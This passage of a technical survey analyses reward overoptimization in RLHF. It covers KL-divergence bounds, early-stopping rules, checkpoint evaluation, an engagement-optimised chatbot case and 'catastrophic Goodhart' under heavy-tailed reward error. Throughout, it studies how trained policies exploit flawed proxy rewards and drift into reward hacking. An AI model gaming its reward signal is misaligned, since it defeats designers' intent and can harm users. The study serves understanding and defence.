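The proof follows from the solution to the KL-penalised objective, where no policy can score more than β ln Z. Set the penalty strength to 1 and use t(V − μ) as the reward, where t is any positive number. This gives

t(E_π[V] − μ) − KL(π‖π0) ≤ ln E_0[exp(t(V − μ))]

For a normal distribution the right-hand side is t²σ²/2. Since the KL divergence is at most K, dividing by t gives

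E_π[V] − μ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This is true for every positive t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ. Both terms then equal σ√(K/2), so their sum is σ√(2K).

A KL divergence of 2 nats allows a gain of at most two standard deviations, and a gain of four takes at least 8 nats. Best-of-n comes close to this limit if the proxy is perfect. With n = 100, its KL divergence is 3.62 nats and its average gain is 2.51 standard deviations, while the limit at that divergence is 2.69.

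The same proof applied to −V shows that a policy can't lose more than σ√(2K). This guarantee depends on true reward being normally distributed under the reference policy, which makes disasters of many standard deviations almost impossible. If the reference policy has a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster far worse than that, a policy can stay within a few nats of it and lose much more than σ√(2K).

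### How much distance the data can support

A KL budget is only useful if the designer knows which replies are better. Aouad and colleagues therefore add a limit based on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. These comparisons involve at most 2M replies. If a fraction p of all replies is relevant to a given prompt, on average at most 2pM of the compared replies are candidates for it. The data reveal nothing about any other reply, whose expected reward remains μ. The gain therefore can't exceed the expected gain from picking the best of the compared candidates, and this leads to

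E_π[V] − μ ≤ σ√( 2 × min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

To show that a policy can get near this limit, they compare every pair among about √(2M) replies. This yields a complete ranking. The policy draws about e^K of the relevant ones at random and picks the highest-ranked. For large K and M its gain approaches

σ√( 2 × min{ K, ln(p√(2M)) } )

Taking the square root of M halves its logarithm, so for fixed p and large M the two expressions differ by a factor of at most about √2. Noisy labels change the constants for finite M but not the growth rate. The best achievable gain therefore grows roughly as √min(log M, K).

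Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the budget K grow like log(pM). A smaller budget wastes information in the comparisons, while a larger one risks overoptimization. With ten times as much data, the recommended budget rises by only about 2.3 nats.

This advice gives a growth rate but not a specific budget. With 300,000 comparisons, the two expressions level off at 13.3 and 6.7 nats if p = 1, and at 8.7 and 2.0 nats if p = 1%. Nobody knows p for a real system, since it stands in for how well comparisons on some prompts generalise to others.

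The theorem also doesn't predict that an excessive budget lowers true reward. Its proof uses a proxy that gives each reply its expected true reward given the data. Proxy and true reward are then equal on average for any policy based on that data, so increasing K beyond the useful limit leaves true reward unchanged. The warning about overoptimization comes from experiments with trained proxies, which can be systematically wrong.

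### Testing the data limit

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward. They sampled 600 replies to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them to make 300,000 comparisons. They then trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on subsets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, or about 8 nats from the reference. They also tried exponential tilting by reweighting the same sampled replies.

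They then fitted curves of the form a + b × f(M) to the peak rewards of ten models at a time. The table gives R², the share of variation each curve explains, for four of the ten settings.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
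| 4B | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

With exact labels, the predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation for all three proxy sizes. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the exact ones, it explained about 95% to 96%. The results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M.

The results distinguish less clearly between √(log M) and log M, because ln M only doubles over the tested range, from 6.4 to 12.6, and the two curves have nearly the same shape there. Statistical tests favoured the square root for the two larger proxies with exact labels but could not separate the curves for the smallest proxy.

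In the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the gold rewards were not normally distributed and had a longer tail of bad replies than of good ones. The model therefore fit despite some departure from its assumptions, at least up to a distance of about 8 nats. The experiments used no human labels or reinforcement learning, and the researchers located each peak with the gold model, which a developer training on human preferences would not have.

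### Why optimisation can end below the reference

In Aouad and colleagues' model, a policy that selects replies by an irrelevant score earns μ, the same true reward as the reference policy, so optimising a useless proxy wastes effort but does not reduce true reward. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study a similar selection problem in which most outcomes a capable agent could bring about are much worse than the present state.

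Marklund and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot. With random, untrained controls, it falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They define a catastrophe as an average true reward below a threshold set between the true rewards of these two outcomes. The harm comes from competence, because an incompetent agent can't reach the extreme outcomes that its proxy favours.

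They prove a lower limit on the information that a proxy must contain about the true reward if a fully capable agent is to avoid catastrophe. The number of bits is at least

(1/p_att) × KL( Bern(v₁) ‖ Bern(v₀) )

Bern(v) is a coin that lands heads with probability v. The catastrophe threshold is v₁, and v₀ is slightly above the true reward from optimising a random reward function. The attainability p_att is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. If p_att is low, the proxy must rank many safe alternatives correctly, because most of them will turn out to be impossible.

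Marklund and colleagues suggest that for an agent maintaining a company's software, specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and a safe proxy might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The conclusion depends heavily on these estimates. If v₁ = 0.5, v₀ = 0.001 and p_att is one in a million, the formula gives only about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. The requirement grows in proportion to 1/p_att, but only with the logarithm of how rare safe outcomes are. It becomes prohibitive if p_att is many orders of magnitude smaller, or if safe outcomes are so rare that identifying one takes terabytes.

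The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about similar ones, but reward models are useful because they generalise. An extended version lets outcomes in the same group share a reward and applies p_att to the whole group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not help, since similar outcomes may all be attainable or unattainable together. That is plausible for narrow groups, but in most environments an agent could probably reach some outcome in a broad group such as "the software keeps working".

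Another of their theorems concerns an agent with a KL penalty towards the best policies that a designer could choose without any information. If some of those policies work better than others, then some proxy and some penalty strength allow the agent to do better than those policies, however little information the designer can supply. Together with the catastrophe result, this gives a theoretical version of Gao and colleagues' curve, in which a little optimisation helps and a lot does harm. The theorem does not show that a particular proxy will help or how much optimisation is safe.

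### Equal KL divergence, different true reward

Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence measures optimisation well within one method but is poor for comparing methods. The divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n, whereas in their reinforcement learning runs without a penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of updates. The two methods look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward.

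Part of a policy's divergence from the reference can come from changes that don't affect true reward. Suppose a model uses British spelling in half its replies and training makes it do so in all of them. This change produces a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and leaves true reward unchanged if readers don't care about spelling. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 also has a divergence of 0.69 nats, but with a perfect proxy and normally distributed rewards, it raises mean true reward by 0.80 standard deviations. A policy that makes both changes has twice the quantilizer's divergence but the same true reward.

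Rafailov and colleagues found a similar discrepancy in trained models. DPO tends to make summaries longer, so they added a length penalty to the objective. The resulting 2.8-billion-parameter models had different win rates from ordinary DPO models at the same KL divergence. The penalized models did worse at low divergence, and overoptimization still occurred.

They also measured how well a reply's length predicted its log probability ratio between the trained model and the reference. Length was a better predictor for smaller models and, at every model size, for smaller KL budgets. They suggest that a model with little room to change relies more on simple features. If so, a tight budget limits how far the policy moves but may make it more likely to move towards a crude feature such as length.

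## Early stopping

If each update is small, stopping after a few updates keeps the policy close to where it started, even though the objective has no penalty and doesn't refer to the starting policy. The number of updates then controls how far the policy moves, as β does in a KL penalty, and in one idealised case the two methods give exactly the same policy.

### The exact match with a KL penalty

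Suppose a model chooses among a finite set of replies to one prompt. Each update multiplies every reply's probability by exp(ηU(y)), where η is the learning rate, and rescales:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(ηU(y))

The multipliers accumulate, so after t updates

π_t(y) ∝ π0(y) exp(ηtU(y))

The KL-penalised solution is proportional to π0(y) exp(U(y)/β). The two policies are therefore identical when

β = 1/(ηt)

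Training for twice as long has the same effect as halving the penalty.

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that natural gradient ascent takes this multiplicative form when every action has its own parameter. Natural gradient ascent measures a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities rather than its parameters. The paper's formula uses the advantage instead of U, but for a single reply the update is the same, because the advantage is U minus the policy's average, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) notes that each such step also solves a KL-penalised problem in which the previous policy is the reference. Training for t steps is therefore the same as solving that problem t times with a penalty of 1/η, resetting the reference to the current policy each time.

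The table applies these updates to the earlier example of an ordinary reply, a good reply and an exploit, with η = 0.1.

| Updates | Equivalent β | KL divergence | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite | 0 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.05 nats | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 0.35 nats | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.75 nats | 1.46 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 3.95 nats | 3.72 | −0.85 |

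True reward peaks after about four updates and is below the reference policy's level by the eighth. Differentiating the formula for π_t gives the reason:

rate of change of E_π[V] with respect to ηt = covariance of U and V under the current policy

True reward rises as long as the proxy is positively correlated with it across the replies the model currently gives. Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy reward as one that meets this condition at the start of training, so a small enough amount of training on such a proxy always helps. Proxy reward changes at a rate equal to its own variance, which is never negative, so it keeps rising after true reward has started to fall.

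Designers often combine a KL penalty with a limited training run. Under the same idealised updates, the log probability ratio after t updates is 1 − (1 − ηβ)^t times its final value, apart from a constant. With η = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the log ratio reaches 64% of its final value after 20 updates, which gives the same policy as about 13 updates without a penalty.

Statisticians have long known of a similar relation in linear regression. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) compares gradient descent with ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. It proves that gradient descent with tiny steps, stopped at time t, has at most 1.69 times the risk (expected error) of ridge regression with penalty strength 1/t.

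### Why ordinary training leaves this path

Ordinary gradient ascent changes a reply's parameter in proportion to both its current probability and its advantage, so the parameters of rare replies change slowly at first. In the three-reply example, the first multiplicative update raises the log-odds of the exploit over the good reply by 3η. An ordinary gradient step lowers them by about 0.16η, because the good reply starts out 29 times as common. The delay helps in this case, but it would hurt if the exploit were common and the good reply rare.

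Neural networks also share parameters between prompts, so training on one prompt changes the replies to others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, measured this effect with a small transformer and 64 single-digit multiplication problems. A faulty checker accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong answer to each problem. Since both earned the same reward, multiplicative updates would not change the odds between them, and the share of wrong answers among accepted ones would stay at its starting value of about 13% however long training ran.

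In the trained network, the share fell to 2.5% when the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, the share averaged 16%, though results varied widely between runs, and with GRPO it rose by 66 percentage points. Each problem on which the checker accepts a wrong answer makes the whole network more likely to give that answer, and each problem on which the checker rejects it makes the network less likely to give it. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the outcome no longer depended on how many problems shared the wrong answer.

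The learning rate mattered too, and tripling it made the shared wrong answer's share rise by 60 points instead of 3. A network with about 100,000 parameters is very different from a language model, but the experiment shows that ηt doesn't determine where training ends up. So although Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted like early stopping in their setup, the algebra above doesn't guarantee the same result elsewhere.

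### Policies as points and rewards as directions

Karwowski and colleagues explain the rise and fall of true reward with geometry. A policy's occupancy measure lists how often the policy visits each state-action pair, so it is a point in a space with one dimension per pair. Expected reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for its pair. A reward function is therefore a direction in the same space, and expected reward rises steadily along it.

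The points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Its corners are policies that always take the same action in a given state. The angle between two reward functions, taken within the space the polytope occupies, measures how much they differ. At 0° they rank all policies identically, and at 90° moving in the direction of one doesn't change the value of the other.

In two dimensions, the polytope is like the floor of a room with straight walls. Suppose proxy reward increases fastest to the north and true reward increases fastest 60° east of north, each by 1 per metre. Starting in the middle of the room, the policy moves north, and each metre raises true reward by cos 60°, or 0.5.

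The policy then reaches a wall running north-west and can't go further north. Sliding along the wall still raises proxy reward by cos 45°, or 0.71 per metre, but it now lowers true reward by 0.26 per metre because the slide is 105° away from the direction of true reward. True reward keeps falling until the policy reaches a corner where proxy reward can't increase any more.

If true reward pointed only 30° east of north, the path along the same wall would be 75° from that direction, and following it would still raise true reward by 0.26 per metre. Sliding along a wall lowers true reward only if the proxy is wrong enough and the wall turns the path away from the direction of true reward.

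With many states, the path meets one face of the polytope after another. Because the polytope is convex, proxy reward never rises faster per unit of distance after a turn than before it. The path therefore turns further and further away from the proxy's direction, which makes a fall in true reward more likely late in training.

### The stopping rule

Designers don't know the direction of true reward, but suppose they know that it lies within an angle θ of the proxy. If the path runs at an angle α to the proxy, then in the worst case it runs at α + θ to true reward. True reward can't fall while α + θ is at most 90°, which is the same as cos α ≥ sin θ. The quantity cos α doesn't depend on true reward: it is the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance, divided by the length |U| of the proxy's direction vector. The rule is to stop before the first update for which

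gain in proxy reward / distance moved < |U| × sin θ

In the room, |U| is 1. The gain drops to 0.71 at the wall, which is below the threshold of 0.87 for θ = 60°, so training stops there. At θ = 30° training continues, because the threshold is only 0.5.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that no update before the stop lowers true reward, provided the actual angle is at most θ. If the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases along the path, the rule also picks the stopping point with the best guaranteed true reward. If that gain sometimes increases, the rule may stop at a worse point, but true reward still doesn't fall.

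Unlike a KL budget, the early-stopping rule doesn't limit the distance from the starting policy. A policy can cross the whole polytope if it meets no face that could redirect it towards lower true reward. The guarantee is only relative to the starting policy, so a policy that starts out bad may still be bad when it stops.

Designers can also use the stopping point to judge when they need to learn more about true reward. Karwowski and colleagues describe a procedure that pauses there, obtains a more accurate proxy with a smaller θ, and resumes. If the proxies eventually become as accurate as desired, the procedure ends at the best policy for true reward.

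### What the rule cost in experiments

They tested the rule on the simulated problems behind the earlier figure of 19.3%. These were plain grids, grids with a cliff edge, branching trees, and random decision problems with up to 512 states. For each problem, they drew two random rewards, used one as the true reward, and blended the two in ten proportions to make proxies. This gave 30,400 cases.

Following the steepest path exactly was infeasible because the number of corners grows exponentially with the number of states. The experiments approximated it by rewarding randomness in the policy and gradually reducing that bonus, so they started from a policy that acts at random.

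True reward never fell from its peak under the rule. The table shows the price, as the percentage of true reward lost by stopping.

| Environment | Mean loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random decision problems | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 20% | 10% |
| Grids | 29% | 21% |
| Grids with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36% |
| Grids with a cliff | 44% | 44% |

The rule stops as soon as any true reward within θ of the proxy could fall, even though most of them would keep rising. In the room, true reward could also point 60° west of north. Sliding along the wall would then raise it by 0.97 per metre, and stopping would forgo that gain. True reward would have fallen in only about a fifth of the cases, so the rule usually gave up reward without preventing a fall. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. They also found that stopping early lost less reward when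 the proxy was close to the true reward.

### The difficulty of bounding the angle

In the experiments, the researchers sampled both the true and proxy rewards, so they could calculate the angle between them. A designer has to estimate that angle, perhaps from expert judgements of a sample of behaviour or from the amount of data behind a reward model. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and in the worst case true reward falls as far as it would with no stopping rule.

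A cautious estimate of the angle makes the rule very strict. If the cosine is 0.9, training must stop once proxy reward rises at less than 44% of its fastest possible rate per unit of distance. If the cosine is 0.5, the threshold is 87%, and the rate may drop below that at the first face.

A more basic problem for language models is that the angle gives replies that the reference policy almost never produces as much weight as common ones. In the three-reply example, the proxy scores the exploit far above everything else, so the angle between proxy and true reward is 136°, and no useful bound on the angle would allow any training. Yet the proxy correlates positively with true reward under the reference policy, and the first few multiplicative updates help. A reward model could be accurate on every reply that people are likely to see and still be at a wide angle to true reward because it misjudges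 vast numbers of strange replies. The rule can't take advantage of a reference policy that avoids those replies.

Without a bound on the angle, we can't tell from the proxy reward where to stop. In the three-reply example, proxy reward rises faster after true reward has peaked than before.

### Finding the peak with held-out evaluation

In practice, designers instead measure something closer to true reward. They save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. They then ask people to compare the checkpoints' replies to prompts that weren't used in training, and keep the checkpoint that does best. This works with any training method and doesn't require knowing the angle.

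*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses GPT-4o to compare checkpoints, on the grounds that human evaluation is expensive and comes too late to guide training. Telling a 60% win rate from a 58% one takes about 5,000 comparisons per checkpoint if the gap must be two standard errors. Picking the top scorer also favours checkpoints that scored well by luck. The highest-scoring of ten equally good checkpoints will score about 1.5 standard errors too high on average, so designers need fresh comparisons to measure its quality.

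In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a rule that stops training after two consecutive falls in the held-out score and keeps the best checkpoint. They tested it on simulated training curves, of which 60% peaked and then declined while the rest kept improving. The rule stopped 99% of the declining runs and 1.5% of the improving ones. Stopping when the training loss levelled off instead stopped 38% of the declining runs and 25% of the improving ones.

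These figures depend on the curves that Zhang and colleagues chose. Their healthy runs improved until the end, whereas real runs often level off. On a plateau, three independent noisy scores are in descending order one time in six, so the rule would raise many more false alarms. A false alarm does little harm if performance has stopped improving for good, but a lot if the plateau is temporary.

Some evidence from real training suggests that a well-timed stop can beat a KL penalty. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used an automatic detector of reward hacking to choose when to stop training a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 rated the resulting model above one trained with a KL penalty. The paper attributes this to the penalty restricting the policy too much, so a weaker penalty might have narrowed the gap.

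*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of Meta's chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta used people and live tests to choose between versions. Before the public launch, human judges preferred each new version to the previous one between 50.2% and 52.5% of the time. The reward models consistently overstated the improvement, with estimates of 53.6% to 57.6%.

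After the launch, Meta gave the old and new versions to randomly chosen groups of users for a week. Version 12 did very well on the proxy. On 70.7% of prompts from real users, the reward model scored its reply higher than the previous version's, when the usual range was 50% to 65%. But engagement among active users fell by 2.9%, after version 11 had raised it by 18.2%. On prompts from internal testers, version 12's reply had scored higher only 43.7% of the time, a warning that was available before release.

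Nie and colleagues responded by keeping the reward model's win rate below 65%, ideally at 60%, and engagement rose again in later versions. Once a live test had shown roughly where the proxy failed, they could use its score to decide when to stop. The evidence for the 65% threshold is thin because it comes largely from one bad version. Like a trust region, the threshold limits only the gain over the previous version, so a persistent error could still build up over many releases.

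Engagement is also a proxy. A chatbot that people find hard to stop using would do well in these tests whether or not it was good for them. If the true reward is benefit to users, it may have peaked several versions before engagement did, and Meta's tests would not have detected the peak.

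## Heavy-tailed reward error and the failure of the KL penalty

A KL limit lets a policy make a very rare reply far more likely, because doing so adds little KL divergence. This is dangerous if some rare replies have enormous proxy rewards. Kwa and colleagues proved that when reward error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying almost identical to the reference policy and earning no more true reward than it does. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

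### Heavy and light tails

Let T(x) be the probability that a quantity exceeds x. The quantity is heavy-tailed if T(x) falls more slowly than any exponential:

e^(sx) × T(x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every s > 0

| Distribution | T(x) | T(10) | T(100) | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | roughly e^(−x²/2) | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | about 10⁻²¹⁷⁴ | Light |
| Exponential | e^(−x) | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | Light |
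| Stretched exponential | e^(−√x) | 0.04 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Heavy |
| Power law | x⁻³ | 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ | Heavy |

Under the power law, doubling x divides the probability by eight, however large x is. The lognormal distribution and financial returns are also heavy-tailed. Any quantity with an upper limit is light-tailed. The exponential distribution is only just light-tailed by this definition, and some results for light tails don't hold for it.

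Heavy tails also change how a very large total error usually arises. If the sum of two independent normal errors is very large, both are probably large, whereas if the errors follow a power law, one of them probably accounts for nearly all of the sum.

### Unlimited proxy reward for almost no divergence

Kwa and colleagues' first theorem is about the distribution of a single number, such as the proxy reward of a reply drawn from the reference policy. If that distribution is heavy-tailed and has a finite mean, then for any target M and any ε > 0, there is another distribution with a mean above M and a KL divergence from the original of less than ε.

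The proof constructs such a distribution from a number c and a threshold t larger than c. It multiplies the probability of every outcome above t by the same factor, so that these outcomes have total probability c/t, and shrinks the probabilities of all other outcomes in proportion.

The outcomes above t average more than t, so they add more than (c/t) × t = c to the mean. The contribution from the other outcomes falls very little, because their total probability drops by only about c/t. In the limit of large t, the mean therefore rises by at least c.

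There are only two probability ratios, one on each side of the threshold, so the divergence is

KL = (c/t) ln( (c/t) / T(t) ) + (1 − c/t) ln( (1 − c/t) / (1 − T(t)) )

For large t the second term is negative, and the first is less than (c/t) × ln(1/T(t)). Because the tail is heavy, ln(1/T(t)) is eventually smaller than st for any positive s, so the divergence is eventually smaller than (c/t) × st = cs. Since s can be as small as we like, the divergence goes to zero as t grows.

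In this example, T(x) = x⁻³ for x above 1, and c = 10. Outcomes above t average 1.5t, so the mean rises by about 15.

| Threshold t | Probability of exceeding t, before | After | Rise in the mean | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 14.9 | 1.06 nats |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 15.0 | 0.15 nats |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | 15.0 | 0.02 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15.0 | 0.0003 nats |

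In each successive row, the policy moves less probability, but to more extreme outcomes. The gain stays the same because the outcomes grow as fast as their new probability shrinks. The KL divergence falls because the logarithm of the probability ratio grows much more slowly than that probability shrinks, from 11.5 in the first row to 29.9 in the last.

With an exponential tail, ln(1/T(t)) equals t, so the KL divergence approaches c nats as the threshold t rises. With a normal tail, ln(1/T(t)) grows like t²/2, so the KL divergence rises with the threshold.

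For a normal distribution, the bound of σ√(2K) from the study of true reward and distance limits the rise in the average to 0.2 standard deviations at a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. The power-law example has a standard deviation of 0.87, so its rise of 15 at the same divergence is about 17 standard deviations. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) also covers the problem of finding the largest average within a KL limit, and it too notes an exact solution for the normal case.

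A second theorem shows that if a quantity is light-tailed, a limit on KL divergence also limits how far its mean can rise, and the largest possible rise shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

### From a single number to a language model

Kwa and colleagues show that a language model can produce the distribution in the proof, even though it chooses one token at a time, if each action leads to a known next state and the reward depends only on the final state. Text generation meets both conditions, since the model adds its chosen token to the text and the reward model scores the finished reply.

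The construction multiplies the probabilities of all replies with proxy reward above t by one factor and those of all other replies by another. Replies with the same proxy reward keep the same relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the new distribution and the reference is the same whether it is computed over replies or over proxy rewards. Any distribution over complete replies determines the probability of each next token given the text so far, and a policy that samples tokens with those probabilities reproduces the distribution exactly.

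The KL-penalised objective then has no maximum, whatever the value of β. With a larger β, the gain still exceeds the penalty, but only for policies that favour rarer and more extreme replies. In the power-law example with β = 1,000, the penalty at t = 10,000 is about 20, which outweighs the gain of 15. At t = 1,000,000, the gain is still 15 but the penalty is only 0.3. With c = 1,000 and t = 10⁹, the gain is 1,500 and the penalty is 0.05.

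The formula for the ideal policy also fails, because it divides by Z, the average of exp(U/β) under the reference policy, which is infinite at every β when the proxy reward U is heavy-tailed. A fixed KL budget doesn't help either, because the policies in the construction fit within any budget above zero.

Now suppose true reward is light-tailed and only the error is heavy-tailed. The second theorem then implies that the policies in this sequence gain almost no true reward, because their divergence from the reference is almost zero. This argument doesn't assume that error and true reward are independent.

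### How catastrophic is it?

The work began by modelling optimisation as selection for high scores. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Thomas (2023) used "catastrophic" for cases where optimisation leaves true reward no higher than if nobody had optimised. A reader objected that this outcome isn't very bad, since it leaves the designers where they started, and that it might even reassure a developer. The reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a machine-learning model loses one skill while learning another, and that the starting policy of a very capable system might itself be disastrous.

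The objection is fair, but true reward stays near its starting level only if it is light-tailed in both directions. If the reference policy has a heavy-tailed chance of extreme harm, applying the same construction to −V gives policies with arbitrarily low true reward and almost no KL divergence from the reference. Kwa (2024) acknowledges in the discussion section of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* that if both error and true reward are heavy-tailed, a small KL divergence is compatible with almost any outcome for either.

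### When error is light-tailed and independent

The KL penalty does much better if the error X is independent of the true reward V under the reference policy and both have tails lighter than any exponential. The ideal policy multiplies each reply's probability by exp(U/β), and since U = V + X,

exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) × exp(X/β)

Because V and X are independent, the first factor affects only the distribution of V, and the second affects only the distribution of X. The average true reward is therefore what it would be if the designers had optimised V itself with the same β. As β falls, this average never decreases, and it grows without limit if V is unbounded.

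Some of the KL divergence still comes from raising the error. If V and X are normal with equal variances, half of it does, and the gain in true reward at a given divergence is about 71% of what a perfect proxy would give.

Kwa and colleagues state this result as their fourth theorem, but their proof doesn't establish it. They divide replies at the median proxy reward and derive a lower bound on average true reward that contains average true reward. They then assume that term is infinite, which is what they set out to prove. The factorisation above gives a direct proof under the stricter condition on the tails.

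The stricter condition is necessary. Their statement requires only light tails, which allows the error to be exponentially distributed. Suppose the error X is exponential with mean 1 and the true reward V is normal with standard deviation 1. The average of exp(X/β) is finite only when β is above 1, so there is no ideal policy when β is 1 or less. As β falls towards 1, the average error grows without limit, while the average true reward rises by only 1.

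A KL budget has the same problem in this example. However large the budget, the policy with the highest proxy reward gains less than one standard deviation of true reward, and nearly all of a large budget goes towards increasing the error. The problem is milder than in the heavy-tailed case, because unlimited proxy reward requires unlimited divergence.

### Selecting for a high score

Kwa and colleagues also study a simpler kind of optimisation that samples replies from the reference policy and keeps only those whose proxy reward is at least t. This is a quantilizer that discards a larger share of the replies as t rises. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical follow-up to Thomas's post, contained an earlier version of the proofs.

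With independent error, true reward returns to its starting level as t rises if three conditions hold:

- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, which means that a large sum of two independent errors almost always comes from one large error. This is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed.
- T_V(t) is so much smaller than T_X(t) that the ratio T_V(t)/T_X(t) still goes to zero after multiplication by t^p, for some p above 1.

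Suppose V is normal with standard deviation 1 and the error X has tail T_X(x) = x⁻³. To reach a threshold of 1,000, a reply with V = 0 needs an error of at least 1,000, and a reply with V = 1 needs at least 999. The reply with V = 1 is only 0.3% more likely to pass, so selection barely favours the better reply. If X were also normal with standard deviation 1, then even at a threshold of 10 the reply with V = 1 would be about 15,000 times more likely to pass than the other.

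The full proof divides the possible values of V into four ranges. In the middle range, selection hardly changes the distribution, as in the example. The other three are very low values of V, moderately high values of both V and X, and values of V high enough to reach the threshold with little contribution from X. Kwa and colleagues show that each contributes a vanishing amount.

In the opposite case, T_X(t+1)/T_X(t) goes to zero, as it does for a normal distribution. If V has no upper limit, selection raises average true reward without limit. For any level v, replies with V below v need an error at least one unit larger than replies with V above v + 1, and the chance of that extra unit approaches zero as the threshold rises. An exponential error fails the condition because its ratio is always 1/e. With exponential error and normal V, selection again raises average true reward by only one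 standard deviation.

If true reward has a much heavier tail than the error, selection favours true reward almost entirely, rather than the error. A heavy-tailed error therefore does not always make this kind of selection fail, because the result depends on which tail is heavier.

Kwa and colleagues checked the pattern by simulating best-of-n sampling, with n from 1 to 65,536 and 100 trials at each setting. They drew V from a normal distribution or a mildly heavy-tailed one, with standard deviation 2. They drew X from several distributions, all with standard deviation 1 except the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, which has infinite variance.

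| Error distribution | What happened to true reward |
|---|---|
| Normal | Rose throughout |
| Lognormal or Student's t | In five of six cases, rose and then began to fall at n of about 100 to 1,000; in the sixth, peaked near the largest n |
| Lévy | Never rose clearly above its starting level |

In all but the Lévy cases, the correlation between proxy and true reward was about 0.89 under the reference policy, so a designer who checked the proxy on ordinary replies would have thought it very good.

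Best-of-n needs far more divergence than the construction in the first theorem. With a power-law proxy reward, T(x) = x⁻³, the best of 1,000 replies averages about 12 above the mean and has a divergence of 5.9 nats, whereas the construction gains 15 with only 0.02 nats. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the reward's tail falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to constants, the gain in proxy reward from best-of-n grows no faster than about (ln n)^(1/θ). The gain is therefore finite for every n, though with θ = 0.25 it can grow like the fourth power of ln n.

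### When error depends on true reward

Independence is a strong assumption. A reader of Thomas's post gave the example of using smiling faces to measure human happiness. The measure works while most smiling faces belong to people, but fails in a world with far more imitation faces than real ones. The error in this example depends heavily on the outcome and isn't random noise added to happiness.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic* defends the assumption that error is independent of true reward because it shows that optimisation can fail even when the two are unrelated. Under independence, selection can't push average true reward below its starting level, because a higher true reward V always makes the threshold easier to reach. Any theory in which optimisation lowers average true reward must therefore assume dependence.

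Kwa and colleagues give an example in which average true reward stays bounded even though the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. True reward V is normal with standard deviation 1. The error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. A reply that reaches a very high threshold most likely does so through a large error, which can occur only when V is between −1 and 1. Average true reward therefore stays bounded as the threshold rises, whereas it would grow without limit if the same error applied at every value of V. The paper gives the limit as 0, but the correct value is 1, because within this range, replies with V close to 1 need the smallest error to reach the threshold.

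A small change makes the outcome worse than the reference policy. Suppose the error occurs only when V is between −2 and −1. The error still averages zero at every level of true reward, and the proxy still has a correlation of 0.8 with true reward under the reference policy. But as the threshold rises, average true reward falls to −1, one standard deviation below the reference policy's average. As β goes to zero, the ideal policy under a KL penalty approaches the same limit. So light tails and an unbiased, well-correlated proxy are not enough to prevent harm.

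Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out two dependent cases exactly. In the first, V and X are jointly normal. When t is large, selecting replies with proxy reward above t gives an average true reward of about

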